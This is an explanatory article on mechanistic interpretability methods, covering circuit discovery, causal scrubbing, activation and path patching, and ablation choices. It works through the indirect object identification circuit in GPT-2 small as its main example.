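# Circuit discovery and causal scrubbing: finding and testing explanations of neural networks

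## What circuit discovery and causal scrubbing try to establish

Circuit discovery and causal scrubbing are methods for explaining how a neural network produces its output. A neural network is a program that computes its output using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training process sets automatically. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the steps that the finished network carries out, and they almost never know what those steps are.

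Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour and what those parts compute. Researchers use circuit discovery to find the parts and causal scrubbing to test an explanation of what they compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares the work to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software, which involves breaking the object into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and checking them.

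### How a transformer works

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other language models. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Researchers often study GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the result the residual stream. The stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own.

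Each layer contains two kinds of component. The first kind, attention heads, moves information between positions, and GPT-2 small has 12 of them per layer. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector from the residual stream and compares it with a "key" vector from that position and each earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query better receive more weight. The head also computes a "value" vector at each position, averages the values using these weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position. The parameters that produce queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head reads from, and separate parameters determine what it copies.

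The other component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce its output. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

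The residual stream after n layers is then

hₙ = h₀ + Σₖ [ Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ) ], with k running from 1 to n.

Here h₀ is the initial token vectors, hₖ₋₁ is the stream that enters layer k, and h′ₖ is the same stream after layer k's attention heads have added their output. The attention term is the sum of the individual heads' outputs. Transformers also rescale the stream before passing it to each component. Researchers usually handle this by treating the scaling factor as fixed for a given input.

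### The model as a graph

Each component adds its output to a running total, so researchers can split a later component's input into pieces, one from each earlier component. This lets them draw the model as a computational graph, where nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and edges show one component's output feeding into another's input. An edge can run directly from the first layer to the last. The software stores only the running total, not these separate connections, but the graph is still mathematically accurate because the total is a sum.

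The researcher chooses how detailed the graph is. A node can be a whole attention head, or the head's query, key and value can each have a node. Some graphs have nodes for single neurons, or a separate node for each component at every token position. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,000 edges.

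A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that is enough to produce a given behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, give the idea a precise form by treating the circuit as a model in its own right: they disable every node outside it, run what is left, and read off the logits. The word also has an older and finer-grained meaning, in which the nodes are features, directions in a model's activations that each stand for one property of the input. (An activation is the value that a component outputs on a particular input.)

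### An example: the induction head

Language models are good at continuing patterns that appeared earlier in a text. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a model should predict "ley". In general terms, the text contains A followed by B, then A again, and the model predicts B. Elhage and colleagues worked out how small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs do this. Suppose for simplicity that "Durs" and "ley" are single tokens. Two heads then work together to predict "ley".

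1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, reads from the position just before each token and writes what it finds into the residual stream. At the position of the first "ley", the stream now carries the information that the preceding token was "Durs".
2. At the second "Durs", a head in the second layer forms its query from the current token. Its keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is the position that came after an earlier "Durs". That is the position of "ley".
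3. The second head copies the token from that position, which raises the logit of "ley".

The second head, the induction head, cannot work alone because it matches against information that an earlier layer must first put in the stream. That is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. They tested the account on sequences of random tokens, repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help. The heads still attended to the right places. They also found that the weights had the mathematical signature they expected of heads that match and copy tokens.

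Later work needed a definition that would carry over to larger models, whose weights are harder to analyse. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's logit. A head can meet this definition even if no one has traced how it works internally.

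### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who has found an induction head might claim that the head matters for continuing repeated text, that the two heads and the connections between them are enough to continue it, or that each head computes the quantity described above. Each claim needs different evidence, but published explanations can switch between them.

**This component matters.** Showing this requires an intervention. It is not enough to find that a component's activations contain relevant information, because the model may never use it. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe the usual measure, the indirect effect, which comes from the statistics of causation:

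IE = m(x, z = z₁) − m(x, do(z = z₂)).

In this formula, x is the input and m is a score for the behaviour, such as the logit of the correct next token. The component's activation is z₁ when the model runs normally. The researcher then sets it to another value, z₂, and runs the rest of the computation. A large difference between the two scores means that the component influenced the score. Olsson and colleagues ran such experiments on small models and found that disabling the induction heads at test time greatly reduced the models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

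A component may matter even if changing it has little effect on the output. Wang and colleagues, for example, found heads in GPT-2 small that perform a function only when the heads that normally perform it are disabled. Even when the effect is large, the component may be only part of the mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that the experiment establishes only that changing the component shifts the output on average. Other routes through the model may work equally well, and on a particular input the output might have been the same without the component.

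Circuit discovery mainly shows that a subgraph of the model is enough to reproduce its behavior on a task. To test this, researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit, replacing those activations with zero, an average, or their values on another input. If the circuit alone still behaves much like the full model, the claim holds for the prompts in the test. Researchers have worked out what some very small models do on all of their training data, but Conmy and colleagues describe doing the same for language models as currently intractable, so the field deliberately studies one narrow task at a time.

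The full model is always enough to produce its own behaviour, so claiming that a circuit is sufficient is interesting only when the circuit is small. Wang and colleagues' best-known circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. They also asked whether it contained every component involved in the task, and whether each one was needed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) extends such questions into a checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit. The checklist includes tests on held-out data, comparison with null baselines, and stability when the search starts from a different random seed. A toy circuit explanation passed most of the checks but failed those on repeated starts and on ties during pruning. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and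 typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

**Specific nodes compute specific quantities.** A correct list of nodes and edges doesn't show what information passes along them. Conmy and colleagues treat working this out as a separate step after finding the circuit. Researchers usually studied attention patterns and designed experiments for each component, then judged for themselves whether the evidence was good enough. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, replaces that judgement with a general test.

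The researcher first writes the explanation as a graph much smaller than the model's, called the interpretation graph. Each of its nodes stands for a quantity that a person can understand and corresponds to a node in the model. The explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If the previous-token head passes on only the identity of the preceding token, its output after "Durs" in one text should be able to replace its output after "Durs" in any other. A component that the explanation leaves out should be replaceable with its activation on a random input. Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps together and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

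Causal scrubbing is a demanding test. When Redwood Research applied it to a two-layer model, a simple version of the induction story recovered only 35% of the model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. The induction heads mattered, but the description of what they compute was incomplete. The test checks whether a component treats inputs as equivalent when they are equivalent under the explanation, which is weaker than checking what the component represents. Redwood Research acknowledges that some wrong explanations will pass.

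### How the methods developed

Mueller and colleagues trace attempts to read algorithms out of neural networks back to a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart and others, which popularised the standard training algorithm and also inspected the weights of small networks trained with it. Inspecting weights became impractical as networks grew, and much later research relied on correlations between activations and properties of the input. Interventions became more popular in 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues used them to score the causal importance of individual neurons and attention heads in language models.

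Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) began the circuits programme in the same year with *Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. They argued that the network's features connect to form understandable algorithms. For example, they could see in the weights how the network builds curve detectors out of simpler detectors for lines and curves. They called their general claims speculative, and they reported a serious obstacle, which was that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

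Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, brought the approach to transformers in December 2021. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described the circuit of 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses to work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Redwood Research published causal scrubbing in December 2022. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the 26-head circuit and causal scrubbing, later wrote that causal scrubbing mainly contributed negative results about interpretability, and that these results led Redwood to abandon interpretability work a few months later.

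The search for circuits became faster in April 2023, when Conmy and colleagues automated its slowest step, the long series of experiments that removes unnecessary edges. On one task in GPT-2 small, their algorithm kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The algorithm did not explain what the remaining components do.

### What people want the results for

The practical goals that Sharkey and colleagues list for the field include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing a model's internal mechanisms to change its behaviour, and predicting how it will act in untested situations. Redwood Research hoped that a standard test would let larger teams check one another's explanations, and eventually let computers search for explanations.

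Mueller and colleagues give an example of why a model's internals might matter to an auditor. A model might refuse a request because it detected that the request is toxic, or because the request mentions a particular demographic group. The refusal looks the same either way, but a model that responds to toxicity is much more likely to behave well on new requests. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs to know what the components behind the refusal compute, not just which components they are.

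Engineers can start editing a model with only a partial explanation, since knowing that a component matters gives them a place to intervene. But Barez and colleagues caution that even locating and confirming a mechanism does not automatically provide reliable control, partly because other components can compensate for the change. Predicting a model's behaviour requires more than circuit discovery or causal scrubbing directly tests, because both check an explanation against a chosen set of inputs, and the explanation may fail on others. Most current circuit methods also explain the choice of a single token, but an auditor may care about behaviour that unfolds over a long answer.

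## Choosing the behaviour, the inputs and the intervention

Before searching for a circuit, a researcher has to choose which behaviour to explain, which inputs to run, what to measure in the output, how finely to divide the model and how to change its activations. These choices affect which components the researcher finds, so two researchers studying the same model can report different circuits even if neither has made a mistake.

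### The behaviour and the inputs

In this research, a behaviour is a pattern in the model's outputs on a particular set of inputs. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, count the dataset as part of the definition because a component can do different jobs on different kinds of text. A well-chosen dataset can also keep unwanted mechanisms out of the result. Suppose a researcher looks for stored facts about animals by asking which of two animals is bigger. Some components will favour the more common word regardless of size. If half the prompts ask which animal is smaller, the influence of those components cancels out on average.

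The best-studied behaviour involves sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the correct name to the other one 99.3% of the time.

Most experiments pair each clean input, which elicits the behaviour, with a corrupted input that differs in some chosen respect. The experiment can only find components that respond to that difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Pairing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" picks out components that process the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version picks out components that respond to the language. Neither pair will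 reveal a component that responds only to the sentence being about a location, since this is true of all three prompts.

The choice of which words to corrupt can change which components are found. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output. They found at most one of the three when they corrupted only the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using small differences between prompts when exploring, to narrow down what each component tracks, and large ones when confirming a finished circuit.

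Some researchers corrupt the input by adding random noise to its token vectors. This avoids the need to write a matched prompt, but it can destroy more information than they intended. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 40-", and the model gave an 88.1% probability that a number would come next. Replacing one attention head's activation with its activation from a noisy prompt lowered this to 82.5%, while using a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. The head probably helps the model recognise that it is reading a number, and changing the number preserves that information. Noise can also make a result look more localised. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, Zhang and Nanda found that the MLP layers most involved in recalling facts stood out two to five times more with noise than with matched prompts. They recommend matched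 prompts wherever possible.

### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much a component contributes to the difference between the two inputs. The standard version takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Louvre is in", and the researcher records the output.
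3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Louvre is in" again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component then recomputes.

If the patched model moves towards "Rome", the component carried information about which landmark the prompt mentioned. Researchers repeat the third run for every component and usually put the results on a common scale:

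effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the score is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so restoring this one component closed three quarters of the gap. A component with no influence has an effect of 0, and one that pushes the output away from the correct answer has a negative effect.

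### What to measure and how finely to divide the model

Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference, the score used in that example, as do Zhang and Nanda. It ignores anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a head that promotes every name. It also suits transformers because their components add their outputs to the residual stream, so each one tends to shift the logit difference by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. But a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

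The probability of the correct answer is easier to understand but distorts the size of effects. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability can also hide components that hurt performance. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the correct name's logit. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corruption had already cut that name's probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to count as a detection. Measuring the logit difference revealed both heads.

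The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's full output distribution before and after an intervention. If P is the clean distribution over next tokens and Q is the distribution after the intervention, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)], summed over all tokens t.

The KL divergence between the original model's output distribution and the altered model's is zero only when the two are identical. It penalises changes in either direction, so a researcher cannot improve the score by leaving out components that hurt performance. However, it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy misses any change too small to alter the model's top answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider it better for checking a finished circuit than for finding one.

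The researcher must also decide how much to patch at once. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to single heads and MLPs, and then to neurons or features if necessary. In large models this can take too many runs, so researchers often use faster gradient-based approximations. Patching components together can also have a different effect from the sum of patching them separately. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the separate effects. They suggest the layers may jointly do something that none can do alone.

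### Patching in the opposite direction

The procedure above, called denoising, puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the results of noising and denoising can differ, using a circuit of three components in which A and B feed C, and C feeds the output. All three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. If C needs both A and B, noising either one switches C off, so noising finds all the components, but denoising A alone has no effect because B is still off. If C needs only one of them, denoising A switches C on, but noising A alone has no effect because B keeps C on.

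| How C works | Components that denoising finds | Components that noising finds |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | C only | A, B and C |
| A OR B | A, B and C | C only |

Real models contain both arrangements. A head that needs an earlier head's output resembles the AND case, and backup heads resemble the OR case. Backups usually make up for only part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of it, so the original component was still visible but much less prominent. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the theory of causation behind these experiments, in which something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. This test fails when any one of several causes is enough to produce the effect. Mueller also warns against chaining results, because A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting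 C.

A component that passes the denoising test may still depend on many others. For example, a neuron near the end of a model might receive everything relevant from earlier layers. Restoring its clean activation would restore the answer, because that activation already contains what the earlier layers computed. Denoising the neuron shows that the necessary information passes through it, but not where it came from.

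### Path patching

When a researcher patches a head, the change reaches every later component that reads from it. The head might influence the output directly or through another head. Path patching separates these possibilities by changing only what one component sends to another.

Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace connections between attention heads. To test whether a sender head influences a receiver, they ran the model four times:

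1. They ran the original sentence and saved the activations.
2. They ran a version with three unrelated names and saved those activations too.
3. They ran the original sentence with the sender's activation from the second run, while holding every other head at its original activation. They recorded what the receiver would now compute.
4. They ran the original sentence once more, gave the receiver the recorded value and let everything after it recompute.

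The drop in logit difference in the last run measures how important that connection is. Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route through them. The MLPs still recompute, so a route through an MLP counts as part of the direct connection.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. They write the model out in full, with a separate copy of the input for every path. In a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to a running total, the output is

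G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Labelling the copies gives

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

To test the claim that the second layer ignores the first, the researcher changes x₃ to another input and leaves the rest alone. If the claim is right, the output will not change. Ordinary patching of f₀ would also change x₁ and combine the effects of the two routes.

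They used this to test the simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model. The paths in that account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. The figure rose to 73.5% when they added more paths, including ones for longer matching sequences and for a tendency to repeat any word that had already appeared.

### Ways to ablate a component

Patching needs a replacement activation, and a matched prompt is not always available to supply one. A researcher who only wants to disable a component can ablate it instead. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. Resampling ablation uses the component's activation on another input, chosen at random. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

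Redwood Research prefers resampling for three reasons. The first is that the component may never produce zero or its mean activation. If its activations form a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty middle, and nothing in training determined how later layers should respond to it.

Such values can also distort the measured performance. For example, a model's numerical prediction may happen to rise when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation will then make the component look useful on data where the model already predicts too high, and harmful on data where it predicts too low.

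The third reason is that a constant removes variation that the model may rely on. Redwood Research illustrates this with a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but it has learned to use M3 as a backup when dropout disables M2. If M2's average output is zero, then zero and mean ablation both set its output to zero, just as dropout does. The model switches to M3, performance barely falls, and M2 appears to do nothing. A resampled activation resembles M2's normal output but has the wrong content, so the model doesn't switch to M3 and performance falls.

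Mean ablation has the practical advantage that it can remove some information and keep the rest. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template. This removed information about which name was repeated but preserved the grammar. They had found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a fixed baseline.

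Li and Janson argue that resampling measures two things at once. It deletes what the component knew about the input, but it also inserts information about a different input, which may actively mislead later layers. They call this second effect spoofing. Their method looks for the constant a* that keeps the ablated model closest to the original:

a* = argminₐ E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ],

where M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures the difference between them. The damage can never exceed that of zero, mean or resampling ablation. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and a random replacement cannot do better on average than the best constant. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the damage from optimal ablation for the median component was 11.1% of that from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling.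 Li and Janson conclude that most of what the older methods measure is spoofing. The disadvantage is that the researcher has to find each constant by training.

The dropout example shows that the dispute is partly about what to measure. Optimal ablation would also make M2 look unimportant, because zero is one of the constants it can choose. That is correct as a measure of how well the model could do without M2, but not of what M2 contributes when the model runs normally, which is usually what a circuit should explain. Resampling is better for measuring that contribution, although some of the damage it does may come from misleading the model. The choice of ablation also affects a finished circuit's score.

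Even a real activation can put the model in an unrealistic state, because an activation taken from one input may clash with what the model has computed from another. Patching only part of an activation can also make the activation itself unrealistic. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example where all of a model's activations lie within a circle of radius r. Combining one coordinate from a point on the edge with the other coordinate from a different point can produce an activation at distance r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. They found that several common interventions produced activations unlike the model's normal ones. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but an unusual activation may also switch on a pathway that the model does not normally use and produce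 the output the researcher expected.

### Interaction effects

Patching results can mislead even when the activations are realistic, because a component's effect may depend on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out how this enters the standard measurements. They write a for the clean input, a′ for the corrupted input and M for the component. Y(a) is the score in the clean run, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the score when M alone takes its corrupted activation. Noising then measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

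NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The difference between them is the interaction effect (INT), so NIE = PIE + INT. In the AND circuit, with an output of 1 for on and 0 for off, component A has an NIE of 1 and a PIE of 0, which gives an interaction of +1. In the OR circuit the NIE is 0 and the PIE is 1, which gives −1. The total difference between the clean and corrupted runs also includes the effect of everything that bypasses the component, the pure direct effect (PDE):

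Y(a) − Y(a′) = PIE + PDE + INT, where PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′).

Every component in a transformer has such a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier information around it. The interaction disappears if later layers only add the contributions of the component and the bypass. Otherwise, its possible size grows with how much the corruption changes the component and the bypass, and with how nonlinear the later layers are.

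Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by NIE and by PIE and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. So when the prompts are dissimilar, the choice between noising and denoising can largely determine which heads look important.

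The name task has large interactions of both signs. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) copies the correct name to the output. Restoring it in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head, but corrupting it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29. Restoring head 5.5, which helps detect the repeated name, raised the difference by only 0.02, but corrupting it lowered the difference by 1.08. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would badly underrate one of the two heads.

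Groups of components also interact. Corrupting the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. This is because the other 118 heads push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted, although they help the model when the circuit is working.

Ranking heads by PIE alone would not solve the problem. Of the nine heads in the circuit that help detect the repeated name, only head 5.5 ranks in the top 26 by PIE. Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead propose measuring the interaction and reporting it as a diagnostic, which for a single component requires only patching in both directions. A value near zero means that the component's score depends little on the state of the rest of the model, while a large value means that ranking components one at a time may miss part of the mechanism. The measure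 does not identify which other components are responsible. Head 10.2, for example, had an interaction of only −0.07, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the three main name-copying heads were disabled. Finding those other components still requires patching components together, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test them all.

A researcher who already suspects a particular pair of heads can test it directly. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a head A that feeds a head B. Let a and b be their outputs, and let a₀ be A's normal output. In the simplest case, patching A makes B recompute along a line b = ma + c, while patching B leaves A at a₀. Now add any multiple of

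(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

to an explanation of how the heads affect the output. The extra term is zero in both experiments, so patching one head at a time cannot rule it out, even though it changes what happens when both heads change.

Kadu and colleagues measure B's effect twice, once with A unchanged and once with A changed, while setting B's output directly each time. They tested one of the name-copying heads (B) and an earlier head that steers it away from the repeated name (A). Changing A altered B's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so in this case the measurement of B alone still held when A changed. The test does not measure A's influence on B's output, because it holds that output fixed. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

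## Tracing a circuit by hand: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The name task that recurs in these experiments comes from Wang and colleagues. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave", and traced the circuit that performs it by hand. At the time, they knew of no more detailed attempt to explain a complete natural behaviour in a language model.

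Researchers have since used the circuit as a standard test case. It is now so well known that GPT-5 can describe its main groups of heads, although in a response printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. Asking an AI system to rediscover this circuit may therefore partly test its memory.

### The task and the score

A typical template is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". Wang and colleagues filled the templates with 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects, and put the two names in either order. Every name, place and object was a single token, so positions matched across sentences from the same template. The corrupted inputs used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", so no name was repeated and there was no single right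 answer.

The main score, the logit difference, averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the repeated one and giving the name that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit does roughly this. It has 26 attention heads in seven groups:

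| Group | Heads | Acts at | Mainly attends to | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | records which word came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" | signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | sends the same signal by another route |
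| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final word | the second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final word | "Mary" | copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the final word | the names | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the final word | varies | copies the name if the name movers are disabled |

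### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the output and used path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly. Corrupting what heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 send to the output greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attend strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to either name, the more they raise its logit.

To check whether the three heads copy names in general, the researchers took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP and calculated what each head would output if it attended only to that position. The name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

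Since these heads copy whatever they attend to, the answer depends on where they attend. Wang and colleagues therefore patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries at the final word. Four heads had a large effect, and patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called these four the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

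The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John", the location of the first "John", or both. To separate these signals, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some had the first two names in the opposite order, some used different names, and some combined such changes. A simple sum described the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name.

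Here position is 1 if the location signal is the original and −1 if it is reversed. Name is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 if the two names are exchanged. The location signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. When both signals were reversed, the logit difference fell to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

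The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the location of the first, so some earlier head must have written that location into the residual stream at the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads. Two attend to the first "John", and the other two are induction heads, which attend to the word after it. Induction heads usually predict that next word, but here their output helps show where the name appeared before. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys identified three more heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) with less clear attention patterns.

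Finally, Wang and colleagues patched paths into the induction heads' keys, which identified the two previous-token heads. On random tokens, the main heads in these early groups had the attention patterns their names imply. They also confirmed that the location signal starts with the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in outputs with a different location caused at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its location caused less than 8% of it. They did not work out how the induction heads produce this signal.

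### Backup heads and negative heads

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together to check for other heads with the same function. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching, the correct answer came mainly from heads that had contributed little before.

They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, choosing those that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another group. They admitted this cutoff was arbitrary. Before the ablation, four of the eight resembled ordinary name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mainly attended to "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that backups exist because GPT-2's training used dropout, which would reward a model for performing well with parts missing.

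The other surprise was that heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against the correct answer. They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this limits the penalty in training when the model is confidently wrong. These two heads are also part of the backup effect, because they did less harm after the researchers removed the name movers, and 10.7 began to help.

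### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set out three tests for the finished circuit. Let M be the full model, C a circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when everything outside C is mean-ablated using the three-name sentences. The notation C∖K means the circuit without the heads in K, which are also ablated.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's score matches the full model's:

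|F(M) − F(C)|.

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits that do the same job, and either is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to keep matching when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

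|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. In the example, let K be the whole circuit that the researcher found. Ablating it leaves the researcher's circuit with nothing, but the model can still use the other one, so the gap is large.

The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gaps were small when they removed random sets or whole groups, such as all the name movers. They then built sets one head at a time, searching for the largest gap, and reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, such as 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, and the researchers could not say what was missing. Few later studies have repeated this test. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, attribute this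 to the test's complexity and the amount of computation it needs.

Minimality requires every head to be needed for something. For each head v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other heads in the circuit such that

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. In other words, removing v should matter once K is gone. With the other three induction heads ablated, for example, removing 5.5 lowered the score from 2.12 to 0.97. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the normal logit difference, but some barely passed. Removing backup head 9.0 lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the researchers had ablated all the name movers and negative heads. Because they could choose K separately for each head, this is a fairly lenient test.

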